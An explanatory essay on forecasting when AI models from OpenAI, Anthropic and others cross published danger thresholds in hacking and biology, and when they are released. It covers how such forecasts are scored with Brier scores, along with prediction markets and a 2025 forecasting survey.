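# Forecasting when AI first crosses a high danger threshold in hacking or biology, and when such a system is released

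## What is being forecast, and how such a forecast is judged

Several companies that build advanced AI models publish rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra protection. These rules centre on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which the company says a model could enable serious harm. The rules cover hacking and biological weapons, among other fields. For several years forecasters have tried to predict when a model would first reach a high threshold in either field, and how soon afterwards people outside the company would have a model that strong. The interest is mostly practical, because a hospital with old software to patch or a firm that screens orders for synthetic DNA needs to know how long it has to prepare.

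Such forecasts are easy to misread because "openly released" can mean two things. In a general release, anyone can use the model, but only through the developer's service and with the developer's safeguards. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can download, run and change the model, and nobody can recall it. Many strong models also go through a limited release, in which the developer gives access only to organisations or people it has approved.

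### The thresholds as they now stand

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines two capability levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs the Claude models, has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones. Earlier versions called these thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and those names are still the most convenient.

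The cybersecurity definitions refer to exploits, which are working methods of using a software flaw to break in, and zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Threshold | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | The model gives people with basic relevant training enough help, over and above the tools of 2021, to create known biological or chemical threats |
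| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, the model finds zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits; or, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, it completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new threat without human intervention |
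| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | No threshold | The model significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use them |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | No threshold | The model can stand in for scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer needs one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19 or worse |

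These definitions use fixed baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with known biological threats to the help available from the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measures CBRN-4 against a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. If the baseline moved forward each year, a developer could argue that each new model adds little to what last year's model already gave people, and no model would ever cross the threshold.

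OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that the company was still testing for both levels in November 2026. But in August it had promised to revise the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### One model, three answers

The same model could cross one company's hacking threshold but not another's. A model that can break into a typical company network largely by itself may qualify as High under OpenAI's wording. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bases its threshold on consequences. The model must give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. If criminals already do nearly as well with older tools, the same model may fall short. Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold. It left the threshold undecided in 2025 and dropped the category in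 February 2026, but it still tests for the ability.

The comparison comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They judge that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe harms similar enough for a common standard, while OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at either of the other two companies. The date on which "an AI model first crosses a dangerous cyber threshold" therefore depends partly on which company builds the model.

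Their remedy is a common minimum, measured in a shared way, which any company could exceed. For hacking and biology, they propose to state the minimum as expected harm. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They do this for the world with the model and for the world without it, then subtract the second figure from the first. For example, suppose that without the model there are 1,000 attempts a year, of which 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm. Expected harm is then $20 million a year. If the model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, expected harm is $60 million, and the model accounts for $40 million of it.

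An attacker has to get through every stage of an attack in turn, so the overall success rate is the product of the success rates at each stage. With five stages and a 50% chance at each, an attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. If the chance at each stage rises to 70%, it succeeds about 17% of the time. Steady improvement in a model's skill can therefore cause a rather sudden change in its ability to complete a whole attack, which is one reason it is hard to predict when a model will cross a threshold.

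Anterola and colleagues then adjust the harm for the type of release. They set access through a public service at 1 and limited access below 1. An open-weight release can be above 1 because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The same ability might therefore exceed the common minimum if the model is released with open weights but not if access is limited.

The scheme is sensible but has little data behind it so far. The baseline for cybercrime is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The attack volumes, success rates and release adjustments are the researchers' own illustrative guesses. In biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. Until an organization adopts a common standard, forecasts have to refer to the companies' own wording.

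### Four dates

A forecast about a threshold can concern any of four successive dates. The first is when a model acquires the ability during training. The second is when the developer announces that the model has reached the threshold, or that the developer cannot rule this out, and this announcement counts as the crossing. The third is when the developer makes the model generally available, if it does. The fourth is when a developer, possibly a different one, releases an open-weight model of similar strength.

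Nobody outside the company can observe the date when a model gains the ability, so they infer it from the announcement. The model always exists for some time before the public sees it. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests for biological risk that began on 26 October 2026, 22 days before OpenAI released that model to the public. Even the developer may not know the date. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompting can later draw out more. A model might be past a threshold for months before anyone finds the tools or prompts that reveal it.

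The announcement also involves judgment beyond the test results. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance, and can add slower studies such as laboratory trials. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, using what the framework calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the same difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research, where ruling out a crossing had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

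When the evidence is unclear, a developer can make a precautionary classification, treating a model as past the threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that it is "treating" three models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. That word could apply to a model that has clearly reached the level or to one that OpenAI could not show was below it. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

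This caution seems right as safety policy, but it makes the forecaster's job harder. Two developers with identical models and test results could announce a crossing months apart, because one waits for proof that its model is dangerous and the other announces a crossing whenever it can't show that its model is safe. Forecasting the announcement therefore requires predicting the developer's decision as well as the test scores, so extrapolating the scores is not enough.

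### The arithmetic of release

Two sums connect the dates:

general release = crossing + delay for safeguards and approval

open-weight release = closed release + open-weight lag

The delay depends on company rules, some of which depend on what competitors do, so forecasting the delay partly requires forecasting competitors' behavior. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too. But it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that it publicly admits the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

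The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, and the release of the first open-weight model of similar ability. A forecast of the lag needs to state which release of the closed model it counts from. If a closed model has a limited release in April and a general release in July, and an open-weight equivalent appears the following January, the lag is nine months from the limited release and six from the general one. The length of the lag is uncertain, but few people expect it to be unlimited. OpenAI itself, in a plan for cyberdefence, thinks it unlikely that a few leading American laboratories will keep frontier hacking ability to themselves for long.

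Each delay added to the estimated crossing date makes the resulting forecast less certain, but independent errors partly cancel, so their standard deviations do not simply add. If the estimate of the crossing has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical miss) of four months and the estimate of the delay has one of three months, the standard deviation for general release is the square root of 4² + 3², or five months rather than seven. If the lag from general release to open-weight release has an independent error with a standard deviation of six months, the standard deviation for open-weight release is nearly eight months.

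The two release forecasts share some uncertainty because both dates are calculated from the crossing date. If the crossing comes five months early, general release and open-weight release also come five months early, other things being equal. In the invented case above, the errors in the two release forecasts have a correlation of about 0.64. A forecaster who misses both dates by the same margin has probably made one mistake, and it would be unfair to count it twice. Getting both dates right also deserves less than double credit.

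Errors in the crossing date and in the delay before release can also cancel. If a cautious developer announces a crossing two months before a stricter reading of the evidence would allow, but releases the model on the day it would have chosen anyway, the delay is two months longer and the forecast of general release doesn't change. Errors can instead reinforce each other. Faster progress across the industry would bring the crossing forward and might shorten the open-weight lag too, in which case the true range is wider than one calculated by treating the two as independent.

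Adding medians can also give the wrong date. A median date is one that the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to precede or follow. Delays tend to have long tails, because a release can slip by a year but cannot come before the model exists. Two independent waits might each have a median of two months and an exponential distribution (one where an unfinished wait has the same chance of ending every day). The median of their total would then be about 4.8 months, whereas adding the medians gives four. A developer may also never release the model, and if the forecaster puts the chance of that above one half, there is no median release date.

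### Scoring a probability and scoring a date

Forecasts take two main forms. One is a probability that something will happen by a deadline, such as a 70% chance that a company announces a High model by the end of the year. These forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the company makes the announcement and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

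Forecasters can expect a lower Brier score, on average, if they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster correctly believes that an event is 70% likely, the expected score is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%. This advantage is an average over many questions. On a single question, the exaggerated forecast has a 70% chance of scoring better, because if the event happens it scores 0.01 and the 70% forecast scores 0.09. The score also gives no credit for near misses. If the deadline is 31 December, a 70% forecast scores 0.49 whether the announcement comes on 2 January or never.

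The other common form of forecast is a median date, which is naturally judged by its date error, the number of months by which the event came before or after the median. The date error does register near misses, but it is much less useful for judging calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. (When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.) A median means only that the event is thought equally likely to come before or after that date, so either outcome is consistent with it. The Brier score doesn't help either, because a median is a 50% forecast that the event will happen by that date, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

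To judge a forecast further, one needs either the range the forecaster gave or a record of several forecasts. A miss of six months is poor if the range was two months and unremarkable if it was three years. Ten independent medians would all turn out too late by luck only one time in 1,024. Three in a row would do so one time in eight, and more often if all three depended on the same crossing. If the forecast date has passed and the event has still not happened, the error is at least the time since that date, and this minimum grows every month.

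### How the wording can decide the result

Resolution criteria are the written rules that settle whether a forecast came true, and for thresholds they can matter as much as the forecaster's judgment. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model named Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met that level. Suppose someone had forecast a 70% chance of a crossing by 31 August. The forecast would score 0.09 if the criteria counted "cannot rule out" as a crossing, but 0.49 if they required the company to designate the model as Critical.

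Whether a model counts as released also depends on how the question is worded. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days, while the strongest hacking functions would stay limited to a small group of trusted testers. Under the definition of general release given earlier, the public could then use a Critical model, because the safeguards are part of what the public gets. If the question asked instead about public access to the dangerous ability itself, the answer would be no.

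Companies also change their definitions while forecasts are open. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels and removed persuasion from its framework. When Anthropic added what became CBRN-4 in March 2025, the threshold was substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. The present wording, about replacing scarce specialists, follows a revision in May 2026. A 2025 forecast about CBRN-4 therefore concerned a slightly different threshold from the one Anthropic would now announce. A question's author can keep the wording in force on the day of writing or follow the company's current policy, and either is defensible if the rules state the choice from the start. A forecast that Anthropic would declare a cybersecurity threshold crossed has a worse problem, because the company's current policy has no such threshold.

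## The first thresholds and the first predictions, 2019 to 2024

Several years before any company had defined a threshold, people were arguing about whether a language model was too dangerous to release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a page or more of coherent English, and declined to publish its weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the dangers as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and automated spam and phishing. It did not mention software exploits or biological weapons.

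OpenAI did not expect to keep GPT-2 to itself for long. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for a public discussion. Its expectation was about right. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, records that several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, and that one of them announced he would publish his copy. Meanwhile, OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August it planned to publish the full model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the version then available changed its mind, and it published the model in November. This forecast of an open-weight release was accurate, but it was easy to make because OpenAI controlled the outcome.

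When OpenAI released GPT-2's full weights, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, had already shown that misuse was possible by retraining GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. If investigators can't reliably recognise synthetic text, their failure to find much of it in use is weak evidence that nobody is using it.

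### GPT-4 and the pause that did not happen

By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 through its own service, the worry had spread to weapons and hacking. The system card, a safety document released with the model, described how outside experts tried to get harmful help from it. On questions about weapons, GPT-4 saved the testers time over a search engine, in some cases several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought this would help people without scientific training most. But many answers were too vague to use, longer ones contained more errors, and the testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. In hacking, GPT-4 could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits for them.

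OpenAI also recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect "acceleration", meaning a race between developers that shortens the time for safety work. They predicted that a quieter launch would reduce acceleration, as would waiting six months beyond the six that OpenAI had already spent on safety. OpenAI did not wait, so nobody can check what the delay would have achieved. Later that month, more than 500 technologists and business leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No pause followed, as Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* noted.

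Defenders of open weights still cite both episodes. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in April 2026 after Anthropic announced a model with strong hacking abilities, notes that people called open models extremely dangerous in 2019 and again in 2023, and that both waves "came and went". This history is a fair reason to ask for specific evidence when someone raises the next alarm, but it doesn't show that stronger models are safe, because the record of models too weak to do harm is little guide to how stronger ones will behave. Interconnects itself treats hacking as a harder case than the earlier two, because weak computer security is a much more tangible problem than the biological risk people discussed in 2023.

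### Amodei's two to three years

The GPT-2 and GPT-4 warnings included no timeframe, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one for biology when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described six months of work with biosecurity experts on the steps in making a biological weapon that require specialised expertise and can't be learned from Google or a textbook. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces unless developers put appropriate guardrails in place.

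The extrapolation starts from a model's power, which Amodei measured roughly as the product of the number of chips used in training, the speed of each chip, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grew by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that power grows by a factor of roughly 6 to 20 each year. Over the forecast period, it would grow by a factor of between 32 (two years at the slow rate) and 8,000 (three years at the fast rate).

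This is a very wide range, and the testimony gives no formula for converting it into laboratory skill. Amodei relied on experience. While at OpenAI, he had helped document that models improve smoothly with scale, and he had seen the trend continue since. His forecast therefore depends on whether general improvement carries over to the rare practical knowledge that weapons work needs. The partial successes of 2023 were some evidence that it would. However, OpenAI had pointed out in the GPT-4 tests that an attacker needs controlled materials and laboratory equipment as well as information. Because Amodei's claim was about technical capability, that objection bears more on how many attacks would follow than on his date.

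Amodei's forecast had a clear enough window, July 2025 to July 2026, but he gave no median or probability, so it cannot be given a Brier score. Anthropic activated its stronger protections in May 2025, 22 months after the testimony and two months before the window opened, because it could no longer rule out that a model had reached CBRN-3. This is a good result for a forecast made when models were plainly unreliable at the task, but it does not quite confirm the forecast. The classification was precautionary, and CBRN-3 requires only significant help, which is less than supplying every missing piece. The absence of a large attack does not count against Amodei, because his warning was conditional on missing guardrails.

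Amodei also warned that attackers might repurpose open-source models if powerful enough ones became available. He did not say when that would be.

### OpenAI's 2023 rules and the forecast they invited

Later in 2023 the companies began to publish thresholds that a forecaster could bet on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, set out four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. It applied them to four fields: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to survive on its own and to improve AI systems.

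Each model would get two scores in each field, one before mitigation and one after. For the first, staff would test the model without safeguards, using the best prompts they knew and versions specially trained for the misuse in question. They would then repeat the tests with the safeguards in place to get the second score. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was Medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was High or below.

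If staff forecast that a model would reach High or Critical, OpenAI's rules required the mitigations to be ready by the time it did. In one of the company's hypothetical examples, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then halts the training until it has safeguards that would keep the model's score after mitigation at High.

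Most readers took away a simpler rule. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) mentioned both scores but described the rule as a ban on deploying any model that scored above Medium. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), labelled the High level "can't deploy" and the Critical level "can't develop further". This reading easily leads to the forecast that if OpenAI ever built a model with Critical abilities, it would not release it to the public.

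OpenAI's framework did not rule out releasing a model with Critical abilities. Such a model could go on sale if safeguards lowered its score by two levels, and under a parenthesis in the framework, restricting a model to trusted parties might count as a mitigation. A limited release of a very dangerous model was therefore possible from the start. General release depended on how much credit OpenAI would give to safeguards such as refusals and monitoring. A forecaster who predicted that general release would never happen had to assume that this credit would stay below two levels and that OpenAI would keep the rule.

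Mowshowitz objected to counting mitigations at all during development. He argued that a model that reaches Critical in training is already dangerous, because someone might steal it and because the training process itself may be unsafe, so OpenAI should stop before that point. He also thought that High and Critical were "remarkably close in time or ability" in several fields. This amounts to a forecast that models would cross the second threshold soon after the first, though he did not estimate how soon.

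OpenAI dropped the rule before the matter was settled. OpenAI (2025) still described it as current in a February update on its voluntary commitments, but in April the company rewrote the framework and removed the Medium level, along with the limit of "Medium or below". The new test was whether safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In September 2026 the company made a model it had designated as Critical in cybersecurity generally available.

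On a plain reading, the forecast that such a model would stay unreleased was wrong, but the definition of Critical had also changed. In 2023, a Critical model had to find and exploit zero-days of every severity "across all software projects", or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Mowshowitz thought "all" was far too demanding and suggested "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of" instead. The current wording, "many" well-defended critical systems, is close to his suggestion. A model can therefore be Critical under the 2026 rules without meeting the 2023 definition that prompted the forecast.

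### Which threshold first?

The new definitions quickly became the subject of a bet. On Manifold, a website where people trade predictions for play money, Mowshowitz opened a market on which of OpenAI's High thresholds any developer's model would reach first, using the definitions as they stood on 19 December 2023. Unreleased models counted, and so did models whose safeguards kept the ability from the public, so the traders were betting on ability and not on release. A copy of Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* from 19 April 2026 shows 47 traders and these prices, which one can read as probabilities:

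| First High threshold reached | Price |
|---|---|
| Does AI research tasks that are a significant step towards model self-improvement | 23% |
| Persuades as well as a "country-wide change agent" | 19% |
| Lets an undergraduate with an introductory course create a known CBRN threat | 17% |
| Finds and develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help | 15% |
| None known by 1 January 2030 | 15% |
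| Enables a new kind of CBRN attack | 7% |
| Carries out a cyberattack on a hardened target, given a detailed strategy | 4% |

Self-improvement leads the list only because it is a single answer, while CBRN and cybersecurity are each split into two. The CBRN answers add up to 24% and the cybersecurity answers to 19%, so the traders put CBRN very slightly ahead and hardly distinguished between the four fields. An even split over seven answers would give each about 14%, and six of the seven prices are within nine points of that. The 15% for "none" is more informative, since it implies an 85% chance that some model would be known to reach a High threshold before 2030.

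However, the prices record what a few dozen people believed at some time before the April 2026 snapshot, by which point developers had already treated models as past the biology threshold. A copy of the same page that Manifold served on 12 July 2025 has identical prices and the same 47 traders, so there was apparently little or no trading in the nine months between.

In the comments, several traders complained about the wording. One asked whether an undergraduate could not already create some known chemical threat without AI, and another pointed out that the usual obstacle is getting materials and equipment, not knowing the steps. A third was tempted to argue that models had already met the persuasion threshold, reasoning that human propaganda had never swayed an election, so the bar was very low. Mowshowitz said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected persuasion to be the first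 field to reach a high level. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 without ever announcing that a model had reached that level.

### Betting on a date

Anthropic's first scaling policy, also published in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model was at the third level, ASL-3, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low level of autonomy. In Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3*, 74 traders bet on whether any developer would release such a model by the end of 2024. Mowshowitz again judged the outcome, and giving a substantial group of outside testers access counted as a release.

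The Manifold market's probability was 20% in one early copy and 4% by 30 November 2024. The answer was no, so the Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.0016. The second score is less impressive than it looks because only a month remained before the deadline. A trader in the comments quoted Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, as guessing that there was a 50% chance of ASL-3 within six to nine months. The trader didn't give the date of the remark, so Clinton's guess has no known deadline and can't be scored.

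Another 13 people bet on the quarter in which Anthropic would finish training its first ASL-3 model. In an early copy of Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system*, the quarters through the end of 2024 add up to 49% and the first quarter of 2025 has 30%, so the median falls at the very beginning of 2025. If Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 classification in May 2025 counts, the median was at most about five months early, because the model must have finished training before the announcement.

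These prices are hard to reconcile with the 20% that the same page shows for the release market. Some gap is reasonable, since a company may finish training a model in December and release it in March, but 29 points is a lot for a few months of delay. The release market also covered every developer while the other covered only Anthropic, which should have narrowed the gap. With so few people trading for play money, it is more likely that nobody had bothered to correct the mismatch.

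Mowshowitz also ran the release question for the end of 2025 on Manifold, with the same criteria. *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* attracted 60 traders and resolved as yes on 23 May 2025, right after Anthropic's announcement. One trader objected that the company had "not yet determined" whether its model had definitively passed the threshold, and that the question was about the model's abilities, not the precautions around it. The reply was that a model which needs ASL-3 precautions is an ASL-3 model. The market on OpenAI's thresholds, which required the judge to be at least 90% confident that a model had met the definition, was still open eleven months later, either because of that stricter rule or because nobody was maintaining it.

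## Biology: the High threshold and the forecasts that came in late, 2025

The play-money markets of 2023 and 2024 drew a few dozen traders each, and many of their prices went stale. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to general readers, was a better test. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and how OpenAI would rate its own models under its 2023 framework. Their answers provide a large set of probabilities about thresholds, all from the same few weeks and with the same deadline, 31 December 2025.

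The respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress and helped write up the results, reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and that four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. One would expect such a group to predict dangerous models too early.

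| OpenAI's rating by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons rise from Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Cybersecurity rises from Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy rises from Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion rises from Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of that comes from biology, since the other two average 0.14. The group was wrong about the only question where a yes had practical consequences, though a single miss at 30% does not prove bad judgement. The other two questions were about a rise to Medium, which did not restrict deployment under the 2023 rules.

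The two write-ups of the survey give different ratings for o1-preview, the OpenAI model that served as the baseline. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists it as Low for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity, while Epoch AI lists it as Medium for CBRN and Low for cybersecurity. Only Epoch AI's ratings fit the survey questions. The organisers asked whether OpenAI would exceed o1-preview's ratings, and they counted "High or higher" as a yes for CBRN and "Medium or higher" as a yes for cybersecurity.

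The same people also underestimated progress in hacking. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human team solved some in minutes but took almost 25 hours on one. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 62%. The actual best was 82%, from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. This was the largest miss among the survey's five benchmark questions. Part of the error came from the survey's materials, which listed the best existing score as 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, and the same rise from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72%, halving the error.

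Not every forecast was too low. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third overall, reports in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated nearly every benchmark. The staff of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, report in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that they did particularly well on Cybench. The survey's headline figure is the median of everyone's medians, so it hides a good deal of disagreement.

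### From "on the cusp" to High

By April 2025, OpenAI had published a system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. In it, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". OpenAI assessed its next models, o3 and o4-mini, as below the threshold. They could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but OpenAI considered the added risk limited because such experts already know so much.

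Anthropic was the first to announce a crossing, in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's evidence review from later that year, describes the trial behind the decision. Anthropic had people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70, according to a comparison of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

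Opus 4 fell well short of the fivefold improvement that Anthropic had set as its mark of significant risk. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the threshold for every earlier model, but it concluded that it could not do so for Opus 4. Its caution is understandable, because the fivefold mark was odd. People without the model scored 25%, and five times that is 125%, so either the scale ran past 100% or nobody could have reached the mark.

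OpenAI followed within weeks, warning in June that its upcoming models might reach High in biology. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web by itself, and treated it as High. Axios later recounted the warning and release when OpenAI issued a similar warning about hacking.

At both companies, the crossing and the general release came at the same time. The companies had tested the models and built safeguards before announcing anything. A forecaster who predicted the crossing but still read High as "can't deploy", the common interpretation of OpenAI's 2023 framework, would have wrongly predicted that the public would not get the model.

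OpenAI put no number on its June warning, so its score depends on what probability we assign to it. Axios summarised OpenAI's later warning about hacking as meaning that a High model was "likely". If we read the June warning as 70%, its Brier score is 0.09, and if we read it as 90%, the score is 0.01. Either is far better than the survey's 0.49, but the comparison is hardly fair, because OpenAI was forecasting only a month or so ahead, had very probably begun testing the model, and would decide the outcome itself.

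It is fairer to judge outsiders' forecasts after June, when OpenAI, the company best placed to know, warned that the threshold was close. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single probability, also carried the survey's CBRN question. The page for Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* showed a 25% chance on 22 February 2025, with eight people forecasting. By 8 July, after the warning and shortly before ChatGPT Agent's release, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) had risen only to 40%, with nine people forecasting. That forecast scores 0.36.

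### Why the forecasts were low

Much of the trouble came from respondents focusing on the first of two conditions, when either was enough for a High rating. Under the 2023 wording, a model was High in CBRN if it either enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or gave meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training who wanted to create a CBRN threat. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that many had argued about the first condition. They thought it would be hard for a model to devise a truly new weapon, and Epoch AI agrees that no model had done so by the end of the year.

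An either-or condition is at least as likely as the more likely of its two halves. Someone who gave a 10% chance to novel weapons and 50% to help for novices should have answered at least 50%, and 55% if the two were independent. A respondent who considered only the harder half could estimate its probability well and still give a forecast that was far too low.

Some respondents also expected OpenAI to play down dangerous results, because a high rating would bring scrutiny. A similar suspicion had lowered the Cybench forecasts, where many assumed that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the error in the biology forecasts, since companies had the same incentive in cybersecurity and autonomy, where the forecasts were better. Contrary to this expectation, both companies announced a crossing in biology before they could demonstrate one,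 presumably because calling a dangerous model safe would be worse than calling a safe model dangerous.

Some respectable evidence also supported a low number. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes two studies from 2024 that found no significant uplift. In one, teams planned an attack with or without a model. In the other, Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts. Respondents who knew of these results had reason to doubt that models would seriously help novices within a year.

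Epoch AI considers that doubt mistaken, because GPT-5.2, released late in 2025, "seems to have met this bar". This is a slightly stronger claim than OpenAI made about GPT-5 in August, when it wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The respondents certainly misjudged what OpenAI would announce, but it is less clear that they misjudged what the models of 2025 could do.

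### Whether a precaution counts

In May 2025, the survey's organisers, Binksmith and colleagues, expected to resolve the CBRN question as "ambiguous", because OpenAI's new framework tracked biology and chemistry differently and no longer produced the score named in the question. At the end of the year, they resolved it as "yes".

Metaculus users seem to have faced the same uncertainty and leaned towards the opposite answer. *AI and Biological Risk*, written after GPT-5's release, quotes a Metaculus forecast of 65% for the same question. But a copy of the page from July 2026, more than six months after the deadline, shows 10%, and Metaculus had apparently still not resolved the question. The drop can hardly reflect doubt that OpenAI was treating models as High, since OpenAI had said so publicly. Forecasters probably expected the question's wording not to be met, either because OpenAI no longer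 gave a "pre-mitigation score" for CBRN or because they thought treating a model as High as a precaution did not count as a score. A 10% forecast gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81 if the answer is yes and an excellent 0.01 if it is no.

The review also quotes a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025. A Manifold market had already paid out because of Anthropic's precaution in May, so anyone forecasting 37% in August or later must have meant the chance that Anthropic would say a model had definitely reached ASL-3.

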